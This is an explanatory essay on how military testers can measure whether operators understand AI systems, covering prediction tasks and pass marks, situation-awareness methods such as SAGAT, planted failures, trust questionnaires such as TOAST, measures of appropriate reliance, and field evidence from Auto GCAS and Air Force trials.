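Suppose a crew uses the recogniser to check a road before a convoy moves. If they wrongly expect it to fail, they waste one minute checking the image by eye. If they don't foresee a failure, the convoy takes a wrong turn and loses 20 minutes more than a check would have taken. Over the 200 scenes in the earlier example, Operator A misses 20 failures and loses 400 minutes. Operator B misses six and raises 16 false alarms, so she loses 6 × 20 + 16, or 136 minutes. A crew that knew nothing about the recogniser's weaknesses could check every image and waste 180 minutes, even though their accuracy from always predicting failure would be only 10 per cent.

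A reasonable pass mark is to do better than any such simple rule, which here means losing less than 180 minutes. B passes. An operator with her false-alarm rate needs to foresee at least 12 of the 20 failures to pass.

The answer depends on how much worse a missed failure is than a false alarm. B does better than A if a missed failure is more than 1.14 times as bad (16/14), but she does better than the crew that checks everything only if it is less than about 27 times as bad (164/6). Above that, B's knowledge isn't good enough to justify skipping any checks, and the unit should check every image until its operators or its recogniser improve.

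Some harms cannot be measured in minutes. Few commanders would accept an attack on a school bus in return for any number of quicker convoys. For failures like this, testers can set a separate requirement, for example that every operator must know the recogniser has no label for buses.

A pass mark also has to allow for luck. B foresaw 14 of 20 failures, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for her true hit rate runs from about 46 to 88 per cent. She needs a rate of about 59 per cent, so her pass isn't conclusive. She would have to foresee 17 of the 20 for the whole interval to lie above that rate. Requiring 17 would protect the convoy but would fail many operators who are good enough. Using more failures in the test would reduce the risk of both passing operators who aren't good enough and failing those who are. It would also be sensible to have the system's own engineers take the test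 first. If they can foresee only 12 of the 20 failures, a mark of 17 would require operators to predict failures that perhaps nobody can.

### Does a good predictor do the job well?

Researchers call the prediction test a proxy task because it stands in for the real task of using the system in the field. During the test, an operator only has to think about the system, but in the field she also has to carry out a mission, use a radio and perhaps watch three other screens.

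Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared a proxy task with a real one. They showed online workers 24 pictures of meals, with a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time. Its explanations were either four pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, other people, 65 of whom received explanations, saw the AI's recommendation and judged the fat content themselves.

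People predicted the AI correctly 64 per cent of the time with either type of explanation. On the real task, when the AI was wrong, people with the similar pictures gave the right answer 63 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those with the ingredient lists. Someone who relied on the prediction scores would have missed this difference. Buçinca and colleagues think the results differed because a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas on a real task they can save effort by skipping it and accepting the recommendation.

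This is a serious objection to using prediction scores to choose between two displays, but its implications for testing operators are less clear. Different people did the two tasks, so the experiment can't show whether those who predicted the AI well also used it well. The participants also had little chance to learn about the AI, because the prediction task took seven minutes on average. The true answer was on the screen, and they would have scored 75 per cent by always predicting that the AI would give it. Their score of 64 per cent suggests that they understood the AI poorly, and a trained crew might give a different result.

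Defenders of prediction tasks can also reply that operators may need to predict well to do the job well, even if that isn't enough. If an operator can't say what a system will do when she has time and no distractions, she is unlikely to work it out under fire. The tactical director who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" needed to know what that order would do, however well he coped with pressure. On this view, a low score is a good reason to hold an operator back, but a high score only shows that she is ready for a more realistic test, such as one with questions during a simulated mission.

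Some evidence links correcting people's beliefs about an AI to better performance with it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes work with StarCraft II players who had "impressively wrong" ideas about an AI. Some wanted to stop using it after seeing a few failures. Contrasting examples of good and bad behaviour, together with consistent explanations, improved both the players' mental models and their performance with the AI. But the examples and explanations may have improved performance in some way other than through better mental models.

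Testers can make a prediction task more like the real one by limiting the time for each answer and giving operators a second job, such as monitoring a radio. Doshi-Velez and Kim say it is an open problem which features a simplified task must keep to preserve the essence of the real one, so testers would have to work this out for each system. The most direct way is to have the same operators do both tasks and check whether those who predict better also do better at the real task. Chandrasekaran and colleagues left to future work the similar question of whether better prediction makes teams of people and AI more successful.

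Such a study needs more people than many tests have. If 12 operators did both tasks and the correlation between their scores was 0.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.8, so the testers couldn't rule out a correlation of zero. With 50 operators, it would run from about 0.26 to 0.68. Few programmes will have 50 trained operators before a system enters service, but programmes could keep each crew's prediction scores and compare them with the crew's results in later exercises.

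## How is understanding tested during a mission?

An operator who predicts well at a desk may do worse during a mission, when she is busy and nobody asks her for a prediction. If fog comes in, for example, she has to notice it herself, remember how it affects the recogniser and act in time.

The mission's outcome doesn't show whether the operator understood the system. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) point out in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that good situation awareness makes good decisions more likely but doesn't guarantee them, so testers shouldn't infer it from performance alone.

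### Freezing the mission

The best-studied method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the human factors researcher Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. Testers first interview experienced operators and list the goals of the job, the decisions it involves and the information each decision needs. They turn that list into questions about what is happening now, what it means and what will happen next.

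The operator then carries out a mission in a simulator. At a random moment the simulation stops and the displays go blank. She answers a few questions from memory, then the displays come back and the mission continues until the next freeze. The simulator records the true state of the simulation at each freeze, so testers can mark her answers against it.

For an operator supervising a convoy with an AI route planner and a recogniser, the questions might be:

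| | About the mission | About the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Where is the lead vehicle? | Which mode is the planner in? |
| Meaning | Which vehicle nearby could threaten the convoy? | Is the recogniser inside its operating envelope? |
| Next | When will the convoy reach the bridge? | If nobody intervenes, which way will the planner turn at the next junction? |

The last question is a mid-mission prediction task. Testers can score the answer by copying the simulation at the moment of the freeze, running the copy without intervention and seeing which way the planner turns.

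Testers learn more from the scores on each question than from a total score. If 12 operators each go through four freezes, each question gets 48 answers. If 43 answers about the planner's mode are right but only 22 about its next turn are, operators can read the mode from the display but don't know what it does, so they need training. If only 20 answers about the mode are right, the designers should look first at the display, which may have the same fault as the steering screens on the USS *John S. McCain*.

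### Asking during the task or after it

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the mission keeps running and the displays stay on. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when she has a moment. Testers then time how long she takes to answer correctly. This treats knowing where to find a fact as a form of awareness, which is sensible for facts nobody needs to memorise, such as a drone's battery level. But she tends to accept questions when things are quiet, so testers learn least about the busiest moments. A slow answer may also mean only that she was busy, not that she was less aware.

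The Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire that operators usually fill in after the mission. They rate their understanding of the situation, the demand it made on their attention and the supply of attention they had to give. The usual score is:

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

An operator who rates understanding at 15, demand at 9 and supply at 20 gets a SART score of 26. If the next mission is busier and she rates demand at 19, her score falls to 16, even if she understood that mission just as well. Critics therefore say that SART largely measures workload. A more basic problem is that people can't report what they failed to notice.

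Green and colleagues say that testers mostly use surveys to measure situation awareness in operational tests. They cite evidence that the SART survey predicts mission performance only weakly and doesn't predict how well people answer objective questions, and they warn testers not to rely on surveys when awareness is critical. Surveys are attractive because they are cheap and don't interrupt the test.

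### Does freezing work?

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared how often SAGAT and SPAM detected a difference in awareness that researchers had expected, for example between two displays. SAGAT did so in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, while SPAM's figure was 64 per cent. In the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, its figure was 94 per cent. That excludes studies that misused it, for instance by freezing the simulation only once or twice, so 85.5 per cent is probably the fairer figure to compare with SPAM's. The figures for both methods may be too high, since researchers are less likely to publish a study that finds no difference.

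The main objection to freezing is that it disturbs the understanding it is used to measure. Losing the displays may break operators' concentration, and a question about the planner's mode may prompt them to watch it from then on. In two early experiments, Endsley found that the interruptions did not affect normal behaviour and that memory limits did not distort the answers. In a later review, she found no harm to performance or workload in any of the 11 SAGAT studies that had checked for it, whereas six of 15 SPAM studies did find harm. However, 11 studies is not many, small studies can miss a moderate effect, and Endsley was evaluating her own method.

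Endsley's claim that the scores predict performance has drawn stronger criticism. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020), which came out before her article appeared in print, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues noted that she had averaged only the correlations between awareness and performance that were statistically significant or nearly so. That average was 0.46, but it fell to 0.29 when they used all 241 correlations from 38 of the same papers. Awareness then accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in performance rather than 21 per cent (0.29² and 0.46²).

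The filter had such an effect because the median study had only 24 participants. In a study of that size, a correlation below about 0.27 would not count even as nearly significant, so the method discarded small correlations. A newer meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), covers 87 studies and also finds a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance. The link seems to be real, but it is too weak for testers to certify a crew on its SAGAT score.

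In military tests the bigger obstacle is practical, because testers can't freeze a real aircraft, and stopping an exercise every few minutes spoils its realism. Green and colleagues suggest adding a small test within the larger one. Some participants would spend less than a day on a more constrained mission, in a simulator or on the range, where testers know the true situation throughout and can pause to ask questions.

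### Planting a failure

Testers can also make something go wrong and see what the operator does. A drone's camera might freeze, so that the recogniser keeps labelling a picture that is a minute old. A column of tractors might appear on a road when the recogniser's training data contained only cars and trucks. The planner might send the convoy over the west bridge when the orders are to stay east of the river. The routing error is perhaps the hardest of these to catch, because every component is working and no alarm will sound, so the operator has to compare the route with the orders herself.

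Testers need three definitions before they start.

- Detection time runs from the first sign of trouble that the operator could have seen to the first evidence that she noticed it, such as a remark on the radio. Testers should also log when the failure began. If the camera froze 40 seconds before anything on the screen gave it away, those 40 seconds are the designers' problem.
- A correct diagnosis identifies the fault well enough to choose the right action. "The picture has frozen" is correct, and "the enemy has stopped moving" isn't.
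- A successful intervention prevents the harm that the testers specified beforehand, and does so in time.

An operator can intervene successfully by stopping everything, without diagnosing the problem. That may be fine for a truck but not for an aircraft. The *McCain* helmsman quickly detected a problem but misdiagnosed it as a loss of steering.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends "failure path testing", in which testers feed a system invalid or unexpected inputs, or cut its network, to see whether it can handle the problem. Testers could repeat these tests with a crew at the controls. For a system that a person supervises, the guidebook advises assessing whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the person, and whether the person then responds effectively.

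If failures are frequent, operators come to expect them, as they do in a prediction task, and will respond faster than they would in the field. Testers can hide a few failures among many uneventful missions, but this takes time. An operator's first failure is the most realistic and happens only once per operator, so testers need many operators to measure realistic response times.

### A 12-second window

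In an invented example, an AI planner shows that it is about to take the west bridge 12 seconds before the lead vehicle is committed to it. In tests, the median operator takes 8 seconds to cancel the turn, but the 95th percentile is 15 seconds, which is too late. Reporting only the median would make it look as if operators had 4 seconds to spare.

But 5 per cent of operators take longer than 15 seconds, so more than 5 per cent miss the 12-second window. The exact share depends on how response times are distributed. They usually have a long tail of slow responses, and if their logarithms follow a bell curve, about 14 per cent of operators miss the window, which puts about one convoy in seven on the wrong bridge.

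If the vehicle needs 3 seconds to brake, the operator has only 9 seconds. Under the same assumption, 38 per cent of operators would be too late, although the median operator would still be in time.

Some operators may never respond, so they have no response time to include in the calculation. If the figures above describe only the people who responded, and one in ten of all operators never noticed the turn, the share who miss the 12-second window rises from 14 to 23 per cent (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.144). Testers should therefore report the share of all operators who intervened successfully, with the median response time as extra detail.

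For 95 per cent of operators to succeed, the warning would have to come 18 seconds ahead, allowing 15 seconds for the operator to respond and 3 for the brakes. This assumes that every operator eventually responds. The designers could show the planned turn earlier, make the convoy drive more slowly near junctions, or have the vehicle wait for approval before crossing any bridge. Training might shorten the slowest responses, but relying on that alone would be optimistic.

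### Mixing real and simulated equipment

Many of the failures worth testing are too dangerous to stage with real weapons. For example, testers would not fly friendly aircraft past a live missile battery to see whether its crew can stop a mistaken launch. Armed forces address this problem with live, virtual and constructive testing. The Department of Defense defines live testing as using actual systems in real places, virtual testing as using simulated systems, often operated by people, and constructive testing as using modelled forces in a synthetic environment.

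A test of the missile battery could combine all of these. The crew would sit at their real console in the desert, with the launchers disconnected. Their screens would show two real aircraft flying nearby, four flown by pilots in simulators, and another 50 generated by software. Testers could then inject a false track like the one that led to the F-18 shootdown and see whether the crew recognize that it is false.

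The guidebook advises starting with mostly modelled elements and adding simulated and live ones as the system matures. It also describes software that searches a model's test space for places where the output changes rapidly. These places are good candidates for a test with a crew because the system is most likely to surprise an operator there.

A recogniser may fail in synthetic fog but work in real fog, or the reverse, so the crew can learn the wrong limits from a simulation. The crew may also behave differently in a simulator because they know that nobody will die. Testers can check for these differences by running a few of the safe scenarios both in the simulator and on the range. If operators take 8 seconds to respond in the simulator and 11 on the range, the simulator's times for the dangerous scenarios are probably too short as well.

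### Workload and physiological measures

The same operator can seem to understand a system well or badly depending on how busy she is. Testers should therefore run comparable missions at several workloads, such as one video feed and then four. They should report each result separately, because an average would hide the workload at which her awareness drops sharply.

Green and colleagues describe an experiment in which operators understood the situation less well under full automation than under partial automation or none. An operator with little to do may stop following events, so a test needs long, dull stretches as well as busy ones.

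To measure workload, testers often use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure and effort. These ratings can reveal differences between two crews that get the same result. If one crew found the mission easy and the other was at its limit, the second may fail when given anything more to do. Military operators rarely work alone, and Harris, Mansikka and Virtanen describe versions of SAGAT and the NASA-TLX, along with physiological measures, that account for pilots working in teams. When testing a team, testers can find out whether anyone knew that the AI had changed mode and whether that person told the others.

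Testers like physiological measures such as eye movements, heart rate and brain activity because they can be recorded continuously without interrupting the operator. But these measures are indirect. An eye tracker can show that an operator looked at the mode indicator, but not that she knew what the mode would do. Zhang, Yang and colleagues reviewed studies that compared physiological measures with direct ones in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*. Ten of the studies compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant of it, and four of those found a significant correlation with at least one eye measure. This is modest support, particularly because a study that tests several eye measures is more likely to find a correlation by chance. How often and how long people looked at things tended to correlate with their awareness, but blinking and pupil size did not.

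Heart rate responds to stress and workload as well as to awareness, so a rise could mean that the operator has spotted the failure or that she is confused. Eye tracking seems more promising for a narrower purpose. When operators miss a planted failure, it can show which of them never looked at the warning and which looked but did nothing. Moving the warning may help the first group, but the second needs to learn what it means.

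### Letting crews do as they like

In free play, testers give a crew a mission and let them carry it out however they choose, often against an opposing force that is equally free. This has the great advantage that crews use the system in ways nobody planned. They might send a minesweeper to chart a harbour, or treat the lack of an alert from the recogniser as proof that a road is empty.

The captain of the *McCain* routinely used backup manual mode instead of automation he distrusted. A scripted test of that mode would probably have simulated the battle damage it was meant for, rather than a crew passing controls between consoles in a crowded strait.

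When a mission unfolds freely, testers can't prepare questions about situations they didn't foresee, and they may not know what was true at the time. Green and colleagues propose a partial solution that uses "essential elements of information", the things a commander most needs to know about the enemy and the surroundings. Soldiers already report these during operations, so testers could compare the reports with recorded data. For example, they could check how many of 50 known targets a sensor operator reported and how long she took. A commander could add items about the AI, such as any departure from the approved route. Green and colleagues stress that nobody has validated this method, and in free play between opposing forces they would still set aside a more constrained session to establish the truth.

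Rare failures also may not occur during free play. It works best as a source of scenarios. If three crews out of ten assume the road is clear when the recogniser reports nothing, testers can script a mission in which it reports nothing but the road isn't clear, and run it with the next ten crews.

### What recent trials measured

The US Air Force has publicised a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which battle managers work with AI tools. After the first experiment, an official said machine support could dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*).

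In the second, seven teams built software to recommend which weapon system should attack a given target. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, another Air Force release, by Henley, reports that the machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone, with comparable accuracy. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

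That is about 300 solutions per problem. An operator who spent ten seconds checking each one would need 50 minutes for a single problem, so she has to know which ones she can ignore. One tool's recommendations were valid only 70 per cent of the time, though a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90. At 70 per cent, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones. The published results don't show whether operators understood the tool well enough to tell which solutions were invalid.

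The evaluation compared people with and without the software on speed, quantity and quality. The Air Force Research Laboratory also collected data on workload and "teaming dynamics", which might contain evidence of what operators understood, but the release lists no measure of understanding. The third experiment, in September 2025, moved on to AI-generated courses of action, and the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* again emphasises faster decisions and better solutions. These are reasonable things to measure in an early experiment, but the results would be more informative if the testers had also planted a few plausible but invalid recommendations and asked operators to find them.

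A shortage of methods may be part of the difficulty. *Situation Awareness Measurement*, an older review by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, found a lack of techniques developed specifically for command-and-control settings, where awareness is spread over many people and screens.

Aircraft testers have a similar gap. According to Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), nobody has yet developed a rating scale specifically for testing aircraft with AI. Testers have long used scales on which pilots rate an aircraft or their own workload. These ratings reflect the pilot's skill and alertness as well as the aircraft, and they can be hard to interpret when the AI is flying. On the Bedford scale, for example, a rating of 1 means that workload is insignificant, which could describe a pilot who is following the AI easily or one who has stopped following it.

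The best-known AI-flown aircraft is the X-62A, a modified F-16 that has carried safety pilots while fighting mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said in 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to switch the AI off during the dogfights. This is good evidence about the AI's safety in those flights, but little evidence about whether the pilots could have predicted a dangerous manoeuvre and taken over in time, because they never had a reason to try.

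## Do trust and reliance show that operators understand the system?

Trust and reliance are easier to measure than understanding. Testers can collect trust ratings with a short questionnaire that suits any system, and software can measure reliance by counting how often an operator accepts the system's output. Testers can score an operator's predictions only if they know what the system does in each case.

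Official goals are another reason to measure trust. According to Mezzacappa (2025), the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for responsible AI makes warfighter trust one of its tenets. The National Academies link trust to whether users accept a fielded system, and a programme has good reason to care about this, because a system that crews leave switched off is wasted money. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of HAI Trust Questionnaires*, found broad agreement that trust matters for acceptance and continued use, but great variation in how well researchers had validated their questionnaires. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) points out that designers and testers routinely treat trust as a goal, even though it may not predict reliance perfectly.

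A crew can trust a system that it misunderstands, as the Patriot crews did in 2003, or distrust one that it predicts well. If an operator knows that a recogniser mislabels most vehicles at dusk, and can say which ones, her low trust in it at dusk is a sign of understanding.

Trust is also easy to confuse with trustworthiness, which is a property of the system rather than an attitude of its user. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) proposes checklists that score how a programme builds its system, for example whether end users helped develop the detailed requirements. The checklists could help testers plan, but a programme could get full marks before any operator had used the system.

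### The Trust of Automated Systems Test

Wojton, Porter and colleagues published the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) in 2020 because there was no standard measure of trust in automated systems. Users rate their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Four statements are about whether users think they understand the system's capabilities, limitations and purpose, and how it carries out tasks. The other five are about the system's performance: whether it is consistent, works as it should, helps users reach their goals, gives information they are comfortable relying on and rarely surprises them.

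The researchers tested the questionnaire on a military-affiliated sample and a separate civilian sample. In both, the answers fell into these two groups, and the scores for each group predicted scores on related concepts. This is a good reason to report the two scores separately. Suppose one crew averages 6.5 for understanding and 3.5 for performance, while another averages 3 and 6.3. Both have an overall score of 4.8, but the first crew needs a better system and the second needs more training.

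Like any self-rating, a high understanding score can be wrong. The operator in the school-bus case could sincerely give herself 7 out of 7 for understanding the classifier's limitations, so testers need a knowledge test or a prediction task to check a high score. A low score is probably more informative, because an operator who says she doesn't understand the limitations is unlikely to be wrong, and testers can ask what confuses her.

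The performance score includes the statement closest to prediction, which is about rarely being surprised. An operator who has learned to foresee every failure of a bad system might give it 7 for this statement and 1 for the other four, while one who is often surprised by a good system might do the reverse. Averaging the five ratings would hide how well each operator can predict the system, which matters most for a test of understanding.

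### Do TOAST scores predict behaviour?

Porter and Fealing tested this at the Institute for Defense Analyses for the Pentagon's operational test office in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (2022). In their experiment, 294 online workers sorted images of full cartridges and empty casings with help from a simulated AI called Helper. Helper was right 90 per cent of the time for half of the workers and 60 per cent of the time for the rest. Half of each group read an explanation of how their version worked, and the others read a text of similar length that did not explain it.

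In the first phase, participants could overrule Helper on each item, but doing so delayed them by one second. In the second, they had to decide before each block of four items whether to sort all four by hand or leave them to Helper. The penalty for an error varied from 1 to 100 points. Participants filled in TOAST before, between and after the two phases.

Participants became somewhat more cautious as the penalty rose, with 56 per cent choosing to sort by hand at the lowest penalty and about two-thirds at the highest. But the final TOAST scores didn't predict how strongly a participant's choices changed with the penalty. The correlation was 0.03 for understanding, −0.07 for performance and −0.03 for the whole scale. With 294 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the whole-scale correlation runs from about −0.15 to 0.08, so any true correlation is probably weak.

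This result is weaker evidence against TOAST than it looks, because the researchers correlated the scores with sensitivity to the penalty rather than with overall reliance. A participant who always used Helper and one who never did would both have shown no sensitivity. Porter and Fealing also suggest that the random order of the penalties may have obscured a link. The participants were civilians who could earn at most a dollar in bonuses, so soldiers with more at stake might behave differently.

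The experiment also shows why self-rated understanding is hard to interpret. After the first phase, people who had used the 60 per cent version rated their understanding lower than before (p = 0.024), while those with the 90 per cent version showed no significant change. The first group may have discovered that they had overestimated their understanding, or the system's poor performance may have led them to rate it lower on everything. After the second phase, ratings of understanding fell in both groups, even though everyone had gained experience. Testers therefore can't assume that a crew understands the system less well than before just because its self-rating has fallen.

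### Trust in each condition

The CDAO's guidance gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives well in lowlands and badly in mountains. In this invented case, drivers decide on each stretch of road whether to leave the driving to the vehicle:

| | Lowlands | Mountains | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretches of road | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Drivers rely on the vehicle | 95% | 90% | 94.5% |
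| Vehicle drives correctly | 96% | 60% | 92.4% |

Drivers' reliance on the vehicle and its reliability differ by 30 percentage points in the mountains but by only 2 overall, so a tester who saw only the overall figures would think that drivers relied on the vehicle about as much as they should. If drivers choose when to rely on the vehicle without regard to how hard each stretch is, it makes about 34 errors on the 855 lowland stretches that they leave to it and 36 on the 90 mountain ones. More than half of these errors therefore occur in the mountains, which make up a tenth of the journey.

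Reducing reliance in the mountains to 60 per cent wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a driver handles 90 per cent of stretches correctly herself, whatever the terrain. She should let the vehicle drive on every lowland stretch and on no mountain one. If she were so tired that she handled only 50 per cent correctly, she should let it drive in the mountains too, even if she knew how badly it does there. The right amount of reliance depends on how well people do without the system, so testers have to measure that.

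Testers can compare trust, as a belief, directly with performance. They can ask each driver how many of 100 mountain stretches she expects the vehicle to drive correctly, and then ask the same about lowlands. A driver who answers 58 for the mountains is well calibrated there, and one who answers 92 is overconfident by 32 points. If the driver who answered 58 still leaves 90 per cent of mountain stretches to the vehicle, she has some reason other than a false belief about how often it fails.

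A driver can give the right percentage for each terrain without knowing which bends will cause trouble or why. Calibration by condition therefore shows part of her boundary awareness, but it is a coarser test than asking her to predict individual cases.

TOAST doesn't ask about particular conditions, so a driver who knows this vehicle well will struggle to say whether it "performs consistently". Testers could have her fill in the questionnaire once for each terrain. *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed* (Lee, 2025) describes a newer measure, responsivity, with questions tailored to the machine and task. In pilot data, scores were higher where the researchers had made the AI more responsive, and adding context made the questions easier to interpret. But this evidence is early, and some participants appeared to have copied and pasted their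 responses.

### Following good advice and resisting bad advice

A simple count of how often an operator accepts advice doesn't show whether she accepts the right advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use two measures that do. A person makes a first judgement alone, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final judgement. The researchers look only at cases where the first judgement and the advice differ and one of them is right:

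relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements corrected after good advice / all wrong first judgements that met good advice

relative self-reliance = right first judgements kept despite bad advice / all right first judgements that met bad advice

Suppose an operator classifies 100 vehicles as military or civilian and is right about 70 before seeing the recogniser's labels. The recogniser disagrees with her 30 times. It is right in 20 of these cases, and she switches to its answer in 15 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 75 per cent. She was right in the other ten and keeps her answer in four of them, so her relative self-reliance is 40 per cent.

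Her final accuracy is 79 per cent (70 + 15 − 6), which is better than her 70 per cent alone but slightly worse than the recogniser's 80. She would have reached 90 if she had switched every time the advice was good and never when it was bad. Of the 11 points she lost, 6 came from giving up correct answers, which is reflected in her low relative self-reliance.

An operator who always follows the advice scores 100 per cent on the first measure and 0 on the second, and one who never follows it scores the reverse. With only two possible answers, anyone who switches at random has scores that add up to about 100 per cent. This operator's add up to 115, so she is slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad. But the evidence is weak, because her 40 per cent comes from ten cases and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 12 to 74 per cent.

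She could get excellent scores without understanding the recogniser. She might know a lot about vehicles and switch to its answer only when she is unsure of her own. To check, testers could show her pairs of images that people find equally hard, one taken by day and the other at dusk, when the recogniser is weak. If she follows its advice equally often in both, she probably isn't using any knowledge of its limits.

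The method also requires operators to make a judgement before they see the system's advice, which many don't do in the field. An operator who has committed to an answer may be less willing to change it, so she may resist bad advice better in the test than on a mission where she sees the label first.

### When reliance isn't a choice

Most tests require the crew to use the new system, because testers need data on how it works. If the test plan tells 12 drivers to use autonomous mode throughout, and they do so 98 per cent of the time, the figure measures how closely they followed the plan. To measure how often drivers choose to rely on the system, testers need a separate session in which drivers can complete the mission with or without it and nobody will blame them for switching it off.

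A free choice can still have several causes. People may rely on a system because they are bored or because the task is too hard to do alone, as Porter and Fealing note. Suppose a driver leaves the autonomous mode on through a mountain pass. Testers can try to find out why by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible reason | What to change |
|---|---|
| She thinks it drives well in mountains | Show her its record there |
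| She thinks her commander expects it | Have the commander say that either choice is fine |
| She is busy with the radio | Give the radio to someone else |
| She leaves it on out of habit | Make her choose a mode at the foot of the pass |

If drivers' reliance on the vehicle in the mountains falls from 90 to 50 per cent when someone else takes over the radio, workload explains much of that reliance. If it falls only after they see the vehicle's record, they probably had a false belief about the vehicle. These changes can interact, so a small test may identify the main cause but not measure precisely how much each cause contributes.

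### Fighter pilots and automatic ground avoidance

Much of the field evidence on trust in military automation comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it calculates that a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

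Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) studied test pilots in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. The pilots' trust depended partly on whether the system avoided needless activations and on their experience with earlier collision avoidance systems. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) reported the first year of interviews with operational F-16 pilots in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. They judged that the pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. The pilots kept a healthy skepticism, and knowing that the system had saved lives increased their trust.

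Pilots also tended to attribute the system's faults to hardware problems. They may have been right, or this explanation may have been a knowledge shield that protected a mistaken view of the software. Testers can discover such explanations through interviews, but they need to compare them with maintenance records to find out which are true.

Reliance is little evidence that pilots understand Auto GCAS, because they rely on it just by leaving it on, and it rarely activates. In 2016 it recovered an F-16 over Arizona after the student pilot blacked out in a hard turn. While unconscious, he was relying on it completely, regardless of what he thought of it.

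The interviews also suggested that a display cue showing that an automatic recovery is near could change how pilots fly. A pilot might use the cue to judge how low he can go. That would show some understanding of the system's boundary, but it might also lead him to fly closer to the boundary than the designers intended. Testers could measure that understanding more directly by showing pilots recorded dives without the cue and asking whether and when the system would take over.

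These interviews have an advantage over most trust research because the pilots' lives depended on the system. *Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings* (2024) says researchers have rarely considered how well trust measures work in operational environments.

### Automation bias in nine countries

Automation bias shows up as low relative self-reliance, because people give up right answers when the machine is wrong. Algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice even when it is good, shows up as low relative AI reliance.

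Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied trust and reliance in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after seeing a recommendation. The researchers varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, and how they described that source's competence. They also measured what participants already knew about AI.

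People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with limited skill overestimate their ability.

This could be a problem for courses in general AI literacy. Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026) reports that the US Air Force was preparing training to give everyone baseline AI literacy, and that about 500 sailors had taken a Navy orientation class. If the pattern in the experiment is causal, a short course might turn some people's mild aversion to AI into automation bias. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to different levels of knowledge, so those who knew a little may have differed in other ways, such as being more or less enthusiastic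 about technology. The participants were also members of the public, whereas a trained crew learns about a particular system as well as AI in general. Testers could check whether a given course has this effect by measuring both aversion and automation bias before and after it.

### Building trust or calibrating it?

Public discussion of military AI often treats trust as something to increase. In July 2026, former Air Force secretary Kendall discussed collaborative combat aircraft, which are semi-autonomous drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that he sees simulations and exercises as the key to boosting operators' trust in these drones.

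Exercises should raise trust only where operators underestimate the drone, for example by expecting it to hold formation in 80 per cent of manoeuvres when it does so in 95 per cent. If they expect 95 per cent under radio jamming and it holds formation in only 70 per cent, exercises should lower their trust. Exercises that always raise trust probably leave out the conditions in which the drone performs badly.

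AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, add to the pressure. In the headline of *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026), an expert urges the Air Force to build trust in AI, and the article warns of fast, reckless enemy agents that may operate with less oversight. A fast enemy is a reason to give one's own agents more freedom, but it doesn't show that operators can predict what those agents will do. *Will airmen trust AI* (Tucker, 2026) says that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with agents. If those permissions differ by task, they will also affect how often people use an agent, so a rise in use after a rule change wouldn't show that anyone trusted or understood it more.

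Officials also explain AI by comparing it to people. A leader of the Army's effort to update its doctrine with AI called it a "resourceful and motivated young officer" who might not know everything, according to Military Times. The comparison usefully reminds people to check the AI's work, but it may also lead them to expect the mistakes a young officer would make. For example, they may assume that an AI that writes a clear summary has read the source carefully.

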